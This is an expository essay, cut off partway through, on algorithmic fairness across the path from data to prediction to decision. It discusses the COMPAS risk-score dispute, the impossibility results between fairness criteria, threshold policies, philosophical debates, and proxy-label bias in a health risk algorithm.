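# Algorithmic fairness across the whole path from data to prediction to decision

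## Predictions, decisions and the usual tests of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how predictions learned from data, and the decisions based on them, affect different groups of people. Such predictions include whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will commit a crime before trial, or an applicant will do well in a job. The subject is older than machine learning. Since the 1960s, psychometricians have studied whether educational tests predict performance fairly, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the field's definitions.

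A predictor is a function, learned from data, that gives each person a score or forecast. A decision rule is a fixed mapping from a person's features or score to an action, such as "lend if the score is above 600". Both are parts of a pipeline, which runs from data through a predictor to a decision and its outcome, and includes the people who act in it. A protected group is a group, such as one defined by race or sex, whose unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. A disparity is a difference between groups in a decision, a prediction or an outcome.

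Most formal tests of fairness are static fairness criteria, which an analyst computes on a fixed predictor or decision rule and a fixed population. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), are among those who argue that fairness has to be judged over the whole pipeline. Readers need to understand the static criteria to follow that argument.

### From an arrest to a decision

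Broward County, Florida, is the best-known case because the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's risk scores for 2013 and 2014 and pieced together the histories of the people scored. Readers can follow a defendant through each step in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

The police arrest someone and book them into jail. Most defendants there answer a questionnaire, and the answers go into COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program from the company Northpointe. COMPAS draws on more than 100 factors, called the defendant's features, including age, sex and criminal history but not race, according to Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017).

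Before anyone can score this defendant, a developer has to learn a formula from data on earlier people. This requires a label, which is the recorded outcome that the predictor should forecast. In its guide for practitioners, Northpointe describes the target as a new offence within two years. But records contain arrests rather than offences, and in a 2009 study the company counted a "finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing". Training is the search for the function of the features that best forecasts the label in the old records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model for 3,377 Broward defendants to forecast an arrest for violent crime within two years. They used logistic regression, a standard method that weights features and combines them into a probability. Given one defendant with such an arrest and one without, their model gave the higher risk to the one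 with the arrest about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

The defendant's COMPAS score is a whole number from 1 to 10. Northpointe supplies thresholds with the score, labeling 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A judge sees the score and then decides whether to release the person, set bail, order supervision or detain. Mitchell and colleagues point out that researchers usually reduce these options to two, release or detain. To measure the outcome that followed, ProPublica searched public records for a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missed court dates.

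In lending, the lender's old files supply features (employment, credit history) and a label (repaid or not). A learning method uses them to build a model that scores new applicants. Each loan is approved or refused by a loan officer or by a cut-off on the score, and borrowers then repay or default. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan divide this path into measurement, learning and action. They add feedback because people's responses to decisions change the patterns that the system models.

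Five letters are enough to write all this down.

| Symbol | Meaning | Bail | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | features | age, criminal history | employment, credit history |
| G | group, 0 or 1 | race | race or sex |
| Y | outcome | 1 = new arrest | 1 = repays |
| S | score, an estimate of the chance that Y = 1 | risk score | credit score |
| D | decision | 1 = detain | 1 = grant |

If a cut-off c alone determines the decision, then D = 1 when S ≥ c and D = 0 otherwise. In both columns, a decision is "correct" when D = Y.

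### The main criteria

The field has no agreed definition of fairness (see the entry on algorithmic bias in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science). But a few criteria recur, and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) still lists several of those below as standard definitions.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when

$$P(D=1\mid G=0)=P(D=1\mid G=1).$$

This criterion requires judges to detain the same share of each group, or lenders to approve the same share. It does not depend on the outcome Y, so it is attractive when everyone is better off with the same decision, whatever they do later, or when the available measure of Y is poor. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova considers it a natural aim in hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

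Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike in certain respects. Write ℓ(X) for the features that someone has declared legitimate grounds for the decision. The criterion holds when, for every value l,

$$P(D=1\mid \ell(X)=l,\,G=0)=P(D=1\mid \ell(X)=l,\,G=1).$$

One test of fairness requires, for example, that judges detain equal shares of each group among defendants with the same number of prior convictions. The result depends heavily on which features count as legitimate grounds for the decision. Gillis and colleagues hold all the features in X constant and measure the remaining difference as Δ(x) = d(x,1) − d(x,0), where d(x,g) is the decision for a person with features x in group g. This difference is zero when the decision ignores group membership, even if the features differ greatly between groups.

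Equalized odds brings in the outcome. It holds when

$$P(D=1\mid Y=y,\,G=0)=P(D=1\mid Y=y,\,G=1)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

People with the same outcome have the same chance of each decision, whichever group they belong to. In the bail case, the condition for y = 0 compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of people with no new arrest whom the rule treats as high risk. The condition for y = 1 compares false negative rates (FNR), the share of people with a new arrest whom the rule treats as low risk. Some authors require only one of these conditions. "Equal opportunity" usually means the y = 1 condition, which for loans means that everyone who would repay has the same chance of getting one.

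Calibration within groups concerns the score instead of the decision:

$$P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g)=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ and each group } g.$$

In each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have a new arrest. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so analysts use a looser version of this test, in which people with the same score have a new arrest equally often in both groups. Predictive parity is the corresponding test at a cut-off. It holds when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have a new arrest, is equal across groups.

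Calibration is easier to satisfy than it sounds, and a decision-maker can abuse it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant. Suppose 20% of black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the rule is to detain anyone whose risk exceeds 30%. The decision-maker uses the available information to score black defendants at 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores it for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the only people detained are the black defendants scored at 40%.

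### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was "biased against blacks". It had compared defendants' scores with new arrests over two years, counting medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives its results for black and white defendants; the first two rows are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
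| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The scores fail equalized odds. Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants with a new arrest were much more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk score.

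In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now equivant) "unequivocally" rejected the charge. It pointed to the bottom row of the table and argued that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. In their reanalysis, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that 29% of white and 35% of black defendants in the low band had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium band and 73% and 75% in the high band. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also found similar rates for the two groups at each score. For example, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

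Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, and that the scales it tested were meant for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. The first objection does not explain away the unequal errors. When ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, and Chouldechova found a marked imbalance at a cut-off of 7 as well as at 4. The second objection is serious, but it concerns whether Broward's courts should have used these scales at all. It does not affect either side's calculations, which were correct.

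### Why the criteria conflict

The two findings are compatible because the base rate p, the share of people with Y = 1, differs between the groups (top row of the table). Chouldechova showed that when predictive parity holds, this difference alone makes the groups' error rates differ.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20% respectively. Both groups have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4.

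In group A, 500 people will have a new arrest and 500 will not. With an FNR of 0.4, the score flags 300 of the 500 who will. A PPV of 0.6 means that these 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags 200 people who will have no new arrest. The false positive rate is therefore 200/500, or 40%. In group B, 200 people will have a new arrest and 800 will not. The score flags 120 of the 200 and, by the same reasoning, 80 of the 800, so the false positive rate is 10%.

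With letters in place of the numbers, the same steps give Chouldechova's identity:

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR).$$

In this example, a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same proportion of future arrests in each. Yet among people who would not be arrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The identity is a matter of arithmetic, so no improvement in the learning method can avoid it while prediction remains imperfect.

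Equalising the false positive rates makes the FNR or the PPV unequal between the groups. If the PPV stays at 0.6 and group A's false positive rate falls to 10%, its FNR rises to 85%, and the score misses 425 of the 500 people in group A who have a new arrest. If the FNR instead stays at 40% and group B's false positive rate rises to 40%, only 27% of the people flagged in group B have a new arrest, against 60% in group A. A judge who knows this has reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group. Chouldechova worked out the first option for Broward. Holding the PPV for black defendants at the white value of 0.591 while matching the white false positive rate would require an FNR of around 0.7, up from 0.28.

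Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a companion result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Scores can be both calibrated within groups and balanced between them only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Balance here means that the two groups have the same average score among people with Y = 1 and the same average score among people with Y = 0.

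The reason is short enough to give. Call the two average scores a (for people with Y = 1) and b (for people with Y = 0). Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,b=p\,(1-a).$$

Balance means that a and b are the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when b = 0 and a = 1, which means that everyone with a new arrest has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet all of them only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

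Mitchell and colleagues collect results showing that demographic parity is compatible with calibration only when groups have equal base rates, and with equalized odds only when base rates are equal or the score carries no information about the outcome.

Somebody therefore has to choose between fairness criteria, and the choice affects who is detained and how much crime released defendants commit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared rules that each detain 30% of Broward defendants. They estimated that a single threshold for everyone would prevent the most violent crime. It would detain 40% of black and 18% of white defendants, and 32% and 14% of those who did not go on to commit a violent crime. Equal detention rates would require a separate threshold for each race and lead to an estimated 9% more violent crime by released defendants than the single threshold. Equal false positive rates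 would lead to an estimated 7% more. They also note that two groups with the same base rate can still have different outcomes under one threshold, because the outcomes depend on the share of each group above it. The impossibility theorems do not cover this case.

### What the tests take as given

All these calculations start from a table with one row per person and columns for G, S, Y and perhaps D, and whoever computes them takes that table as given.

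The Y column in the Broward data records arrests, but the court cares about crime, so Y is a proxy label, a stand-in for the outcome of interest. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people with Y = 0 probably did reoffend. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the measured error rates may mislead. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian make the general point in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that each criterion works as intended only under some assumption about how the recorded data relate to qualities that nobody can observe directly.

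Analysts also treat the rows of a dataset as a fair sample of the people who will face the decision, but a defendant who stays in jail cannot be arrested again outside it, and an applicant without a loan cannot repay one. In this problem, known as selective labels, outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision. Analysts can also make mistakes when they select the sample. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a mistake in how ProPublica cut its two-year data had left too many reoffenders in. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

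In the COMPAS dispute, the D column contained risk scores rather than decisions. The 45% and 23% are the rates at which people with no new arrest had a medium or high score, not the rates at which judges detained them. These figures would measure treatment only under automation, where the prediction is carried out directly. Broward had assistance, where a person sees the prediction and decides. Gillis and colleagues observe that analysts typically assume automation, and *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) finds that the literature takes a fixed link between prediction and impact for granted. A related assumption is that a favourable prediction benefits the person. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) gives the example of a loan, which benefits an applicant who repays it but harms one who defaults.

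Finally, the static criteria assume that the whole population is judged at once. Mitchell and colleagues list this among the standard assumptions and cite work by Harcourt on how, without it, a prediction-based policy can backfire if people change their behaviour in response to the decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own estimates, calling the quantity they maximise "immediate utility" because it leaves out the long-term effects of a decision rule.

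## What could be fair or unfair: the predictor, the decision or the whole process

ProPublica and Northpointe chose different tests, but both applied them to COMPAS scores. Gillis and colleagues argue that the properties of a prediction rule cannot settle whether decisions are fair, because other links in the chain from data to decision also shape the result. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fairness concerns how institutions treat people and what becomes of those people.
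2. A predictor affects this treatment only through whoever, or whatever, acts on its output.
3. The predictor itself depends on the data and on the procedure that learns from them.
4. A change that makes a score fairer by some test can make the resulting decisions less fair.

The conclusion is that passing a static fairness criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair treatment.

### How secure the premises are

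Philosophers dispute the moral claim at the start of the list. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, by Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, defends it. A prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it, so COMPAS scores that nobody used would not discriminate against anyone. Predictions and decisions also have different standards. An analyst can check a forecast of repayment against what the borrower did, but no record shows what the right decision was, so people have to judge a decision by its purpose and consequences.

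That predictors work only through their users is close to a truism, but it matters more than it seems to. Scantamburlo and colleagues consider a bank that wants to maximise profit. Write s for an applicant's chance of repaying, α for the profit on a repaid loan, β for the loss on a default, and γ for what the bank could earn by investing the money elsewhere. Lending pays when sα − (1 − s)β > γ, which rearranges to

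$$s>\frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The interest rate affects α, so it moves the cut-off. Suppose γ is zero, and a loan earns $10 if the borrower repays and loses $40 otherwise. The cut-off is then 0.8. In group A, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance. In group B, the figures are 85% and 60%. The bank approves half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If the bank then raises its rate so that a repaid loan earns $20, and nobody's chance of repaying changes, the cut-off falls to 0.67. The bank now approves everyone in group A but still only half of group B, which violates demographic parity even though the predictor hasn't changed.

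Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts: differences in true outcomes, in how far the records depart from the truth, and in the learning method's errors. Better data and methods can shrink the last two. The difference in true outcomes arises in society, outside the model, and only policies that act there can reduce it.

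A fairer score can lead to less fair decisions. Gillis and colleagues prove that this can happen when a decision-maker holds exaggerated beliefs about group differences, because a group-blind prediction leaves those beliefs uncorrected. It can also happen in a series of decisions, when each step passes a fairness test but the series as a whole fails it. Neither result shows how often this happens.

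Passing a test isn't sufficient for fairness, because the same predictor can pass under one use and fail under another, as it did at the bank. It isn't necessary either. Suppose a court uses a score with unequal false positive rates only to choose which defendants to text about their next hearing. When the score gives a false positive, the defendant just gets one unnecessary message, which is hard to call unfair.

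However, an analyst can also compute equalized odds on what judges decided after they saw the score. The point about users doesn't count against that test, because the users have already acted. Gillis and colleagues do something similar when they apply conditional statistical parity to the human's final decision. So their argument is mainly about where in the pipeline to apply static criteria, rather than whether to reject them. A test on decisions can still miss what happens to people afterwards. For example, equal approval rates don't benefit two groups equally if one group defaults on its loans more often.

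### Evidence, meaning and remedies

People who say that fairness belongs to the whole pipeline may mean different things. They may mean that one has to model the pipeline to find out whether treatment is fair. They may mean that fairness is by definition a property of the pipeline, so "fair predictor" is a misuse of words. Or they may mean that people can correct unfair treatment at any step.

The claim about evidence depends on little more than the premise that predictors have their effects through what their users do. Anyone who has only the scores has to find out, or assume, how people will act on them. How the predictor was made matters less once the decisions can be observed, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. A regulator considering a ban on a feature, for example, needs to know what the learning procedure will do without it.

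The claim about meaning needs a stronger moral premise, that fairness concerns *only* treatment and its results. Even then, the treatment would be what is fair or unfair, not the pipeline. Calling the pipeline itself fair or unfair requires the further premise that the route to a decision also matters. That premise is plausible, since an applicant whom a bank refuses after reading someone else's file has a complaint even if the right file would have led to the same refusal. Scantamburlo and colleagues take fairness to be a property of the entire system. Gillis and colleagues draw the weaker conclusion that an analyst cannot assess fairness purely from the mathematics of the predictions.

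Each step from data to prediction to decision depends on the one before it, so people can intervene against unfairness at several points. But a fix at one step can do harm at the next.

### Predict accurately, then decide fairly

*Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, argues that a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses a prediction but not the prediction itself.

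Suppose a college cares about both how well its students do and how many come from a disadvantaged group. However it weighs these aims, it wants the applicants from each group who are most likely to succeed. Suppose also that grades predict success better than test scores do in the disadvantaged group, but test scores predict it better for everyone else. A group-blind predictor has to weight grades and test scores the same way for all applicants, so it ranks some of the disadvantaged applicants in the wrong order. A group-aware predictor ranks both groups correctly, and the college can then lower the cut-off for the disadvantaged group as far as it likes. In the paper's college admissions example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

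Rambachan and colleagues call this result "equity irrelevance", because the planner's concern for equity does not change which predictor is best. The argument is strong because, if the planner has the right label and sets the cut-offs, altering that predictor only discards information.

Rambachan and colleagues say that both conditions can fail. The developer may have chosen a convenient label, such as health spending, when the aim was to find the sickest patients. And firms often control both the predictor and the decision, without sharing society's aims. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), by the same four researchers, models a regulator who can only ban features. If firms must disclose their training data and training procedure, the regulator does best to let them use any feature that helps predict the outcome. How algorithms affect the problem of firms not sharing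 society's aims depends on what firms must disclose.

When a prediction assists a judge or loan officer, that person sets the cut-off, so the planner again does not. The advice to include group membership may still hold. Gillis and colleagues find a different reason to include it, which is that it can correct the person's mistaken beliefs. Neither argument covers someone who understands the evidence and still prefers one group.

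### One threshold for everyone

Kleinberg and his co-authors allow a different cut-off for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think a single cut-off is often the better policy. In their view, decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can, using protected characteristics where these help, and then treat similarly risky people alike. For example, a woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence than a man with a comparable record, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted gender-specific tools for this reason.

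Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the argument in a later version of the paper. Their clearest example is diabetes screening. If a patient's risk is r, a test costs c, and early treatment is worth b to someone who has the disease, then testing is worthwhile when rb > c. The risk threshold for testing is therefore c/b, or 2% if treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test.

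Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply a suggested threshold of 1.5% to survey data on about 15,000 American adults:

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Above the 1.5% threshold | 81% | 69% |
| False positive rate at 1.5% | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold that would screen 75% of the group | 2.2% | 1% |

The single threshold fails both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to use the thresholds in the bottom row. Some Asian Americans with a relatively high risk would then go untested, and some white Americans would have a test they are better off without. This would harm members of both groups without benefiting anyone.

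Error rates are misleading here because they average over everybody on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they reflect the shape of each group's risk distribution. Whether doctors hold both groups to the same standard depends on what happens at the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, not just those in the diabetes data, the policy that is best for patients violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

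This argument is persuasive for diabetes, but it only partly applies to bail. A patient who takes the test bears the burden and gets the benefit, whereas detention harms the defendant and benefits other people. Changing the threshold for bail therefore shifts harm from one party to another instead of harming everyone. College admissions differ from both cases because places are scarce and people disagree about what admissions are for. Here Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues defend the weaker claim that a college that imposes a popular parity constraint can end up with a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than if it had pursued those two aims directly.

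Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single threshold is sometimes wrong. For instance, a lender might use different thresholds for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. And where arrest data overstate one group's risk, people from different groups with the same score will differ in their actual risk.

The single threshold is a standard for decisions, so its defenders and people who want to assess the whole pipeline disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a judge with an accurate score detains black defendants whose risk is above 20% and white defendants whose risk is above 30%. Even if the score's designer intended a single threshold, the defendants face two, and only someone who looks at the judge's decisions will find that out.

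### Whether a prediction can be unfair by itself

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden tests which statistical criteria fairness could require by constructing a plainly fair predictor and checking which criteria it violates. In the example, each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor forecasts heads for every coin labelled above 50%.

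In a version with simple numbers, 50 people in room A have coins with an 80% chance of heads and 50 have coins with a 20% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. But of the 50 that land tails, the predictor forecasts heads for 10 in room A and 20 in room B, so the false positive rates are 20% and 40%. The positive predictive values also differ, at 80% and 60%. Yet the predictor uses all the available information and treats every coin alike. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

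*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects even that exception. It argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If so, there is no objection in principle to adjusting a predictor afterwards to counteract unequal false positive rates.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that Hedden's coin example leaves out the features that make real predictors unjust, since nothing is at stake and neither room has a history of injustice. They propose that a model is predictively just only if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups cannot improve without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They have in mind cases like exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as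 the norm. The injustice is greater when the poor performance has an objectionable cause or the organisation behind the model is powerful, and smaller when the cause is innocent, as with inframarginality.

Lazar and Stone take a position between "minimalists", who want engineers to focus on model performance and leave social harms to policy-makers, and "maximalists", who want engineers to build just societies. They give several reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions. One is that a judge who justifies a decision by citing a prediction argues in a circle if the prediction was judged only by the decisions it would produce. Another is that engineers who adjust predictions to get the social results they favour may bypass the democratic process.

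Other writers make a similar distinction. In a 2022 paper, Fabian Beigang distinguishes predictive fairness, which predictions violate when they are systematically wrong about a group, from allocative fairness, which concerns who gets what. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, Kuppler and co-authors reserve "fairness" for the statistical properties of the prediction and "justice" for the allocation of goods. Scantamburlo and colleagues also separate prediction from decision, but deny that a prediction can be fair or unfair.

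The disagreement is about whether a model can wrong people before anyone acts on it. Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong the person it is about, though Scantamburlo and colleagues explicitly set that aside. Lazar and Stone's best point is that representations which treat advantaged people as the norm help to sustain injustice in general, not only through one decision. Still, most of what is disturbing about the exam software is what happens to the students it fails to recognise. Lazar and Stone also observe that Hedden's coins seem more unfair once benefits and burdens depend on the forecasts. Predictive justice is therefore a good reason to drop the word "only" from the moral premise, which undermines the claim about meaning. It does not affect the claim about evidence, because a predictively just model can still lead to unfair treatment.

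### When the pipeline is still too narrow

Selbst and co-authors, in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), warn of a "framing trap", the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Computer scientists are trained to draw a boundary around a problem and ignore what lies outside it. If they draw it around the data and the model, they leave out the judge. Gillis and colleagues include the judge, but they admit that their framework still leaves out the history, institutions and changes over time that may be needed to explain outcomes.

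Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. Judging the whole system requires a model of the organisation that makes the decisions, the people subject to them and the society around both.

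Narayanan also criticizes the focus on comparisons between groups. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. Narayanan cites a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, a single threshold for everyone could be even-handed but still far too low to justify detention.

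When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video of a job candidate, the hiring tool Retorio gave the same candidate a much higher score. A tool like this might pass every comparison between men and women and still demean all the applicants who have to perform for it. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them, a difference that a fairness test on a single system cannot detect.

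Several other critics share the view that comparing groups within one system is not enough, though they would put different things in its place:

- Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that predictive punishment violates the right to be treated as an individual, which no fairness reform can repair.
- Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach hold that, against a background of structural injustice, algorithms left to themselves cannot tell which cases are relevantly similar.
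- Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias encode the decision-maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from profit maximisation.
- Kasy and Abebe, in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, would ask how introducing an algorithm changes inequality in the whole population, and who gets to choose its objective.

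These criticisms are partly about where to draw the boundary of the system and partly about relying on comparisons between groups. Where to draw the boundary is a practical matter. It makes sense to include a judge, a police force or a housing market when leaving it out would change the answer, but each addition makes the model harder to test. The complaint about comparison is more fundamental, because no study of disparities, however wide, will reveal that a system treats everyone equally badly. Fairness between groups is therefore only part of justice, but disparities can still be wrong, and attention to them has done some good. Narayanan's own examples include Amazon, which scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, and British police, who changed a tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

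### Whose duty it is

A critic may object that if fairness is a property of the whole process, then no one is responsible for it. The modeller can blame the judge, who can blame the score, and both can blame history.

The objection confuses what fairness depends on with who is responsible for it. Scantamburlo and colleagues give the modeller and the decision-maker separate duties. The modeller must provide a meaningful and robust prediction, along with the information needed to check fairness. The decision-maker chooses which groups to compare, which criterion to use and how much profit or other benefit to give up to meet it. In the example of the bank that changes its interest rate, the modeller should report how the chances of repayment are distributed in each group. The bank can then see, before it raises the rate, that the new cut-off would approve all of group A and half of group B,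 and it is accountable if it goes ahead.

Lazar and Stone would ask somewhat more of modellers. In their view, modellers should test performance over a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to people with the proper authority. This is compatible with the duties Scantamburlo and colleagues describe, and it suits the common case where a company sells one model to many customers.

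Such a division can still fail. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the result as well as for a step. The organisation that uses the system is the natural candidate, because it chooses the predictor, instructs the staff and can observe their decisions. A court that buys a risk score may be unable to change the formula, but it can record how its judges use the score and can stop using it.

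## How the data can misstate what matters

A court that monitors how its judges use a score has to rely on its own records. These records can be misleading if they use proxy labels, such as arrests in place of crimes, or selective labels, such as outcomes recorded only for released defendants. Static fairness criteria rarely reveal either problem because analysts compute them from the same records.

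### A health score that forecast spending

American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records.

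The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

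The label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, a reasonable choice because sicker people generally cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. The score was close to calibrated across races when measured against costs, but not when measured against health.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
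| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. The severity measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so it may understate illness in people who get less care.

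The gap arises because black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. When a group receives less care for the same illness, even an accurate forecast of its costs understates its needs, so a better learning method would not solve the problem.

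To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health in the year concerned, which nobody can know in advance. Three predictors that the researchers trained in the same way on different labels give a more realistic comparison.

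| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group. That group then accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending.

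Doctors could use contextual information from patients' records to correct the score when deciding whom to enrol, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same score. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it kept the same inputs and training process but used a new label that combined health and costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

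This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity in scores, but weaker evidence about how much patients lost, because the study did not measure how much each patient would have gained from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain the most. The number of chronic conditions is therefore a proxy label too, though a better one than cost.

### Choosing features when the label is wrong

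Developers often have no better label than a proxy, but they can still choose the features. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that including every feature that improves forecasts of the proxy, as is usually advised, can make forecasts of the true outcome worse.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 500 commit an offence every year and 500 never do. The police catch 20% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 80% in the other. The table covers the residents who were not arrested last year.

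| Residents with no arrest last year | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | 600 |
| Offend this year | 400 (44%) | 100 (17%) |
| Arrested this year | 80 (9%) | 80 (13%) |

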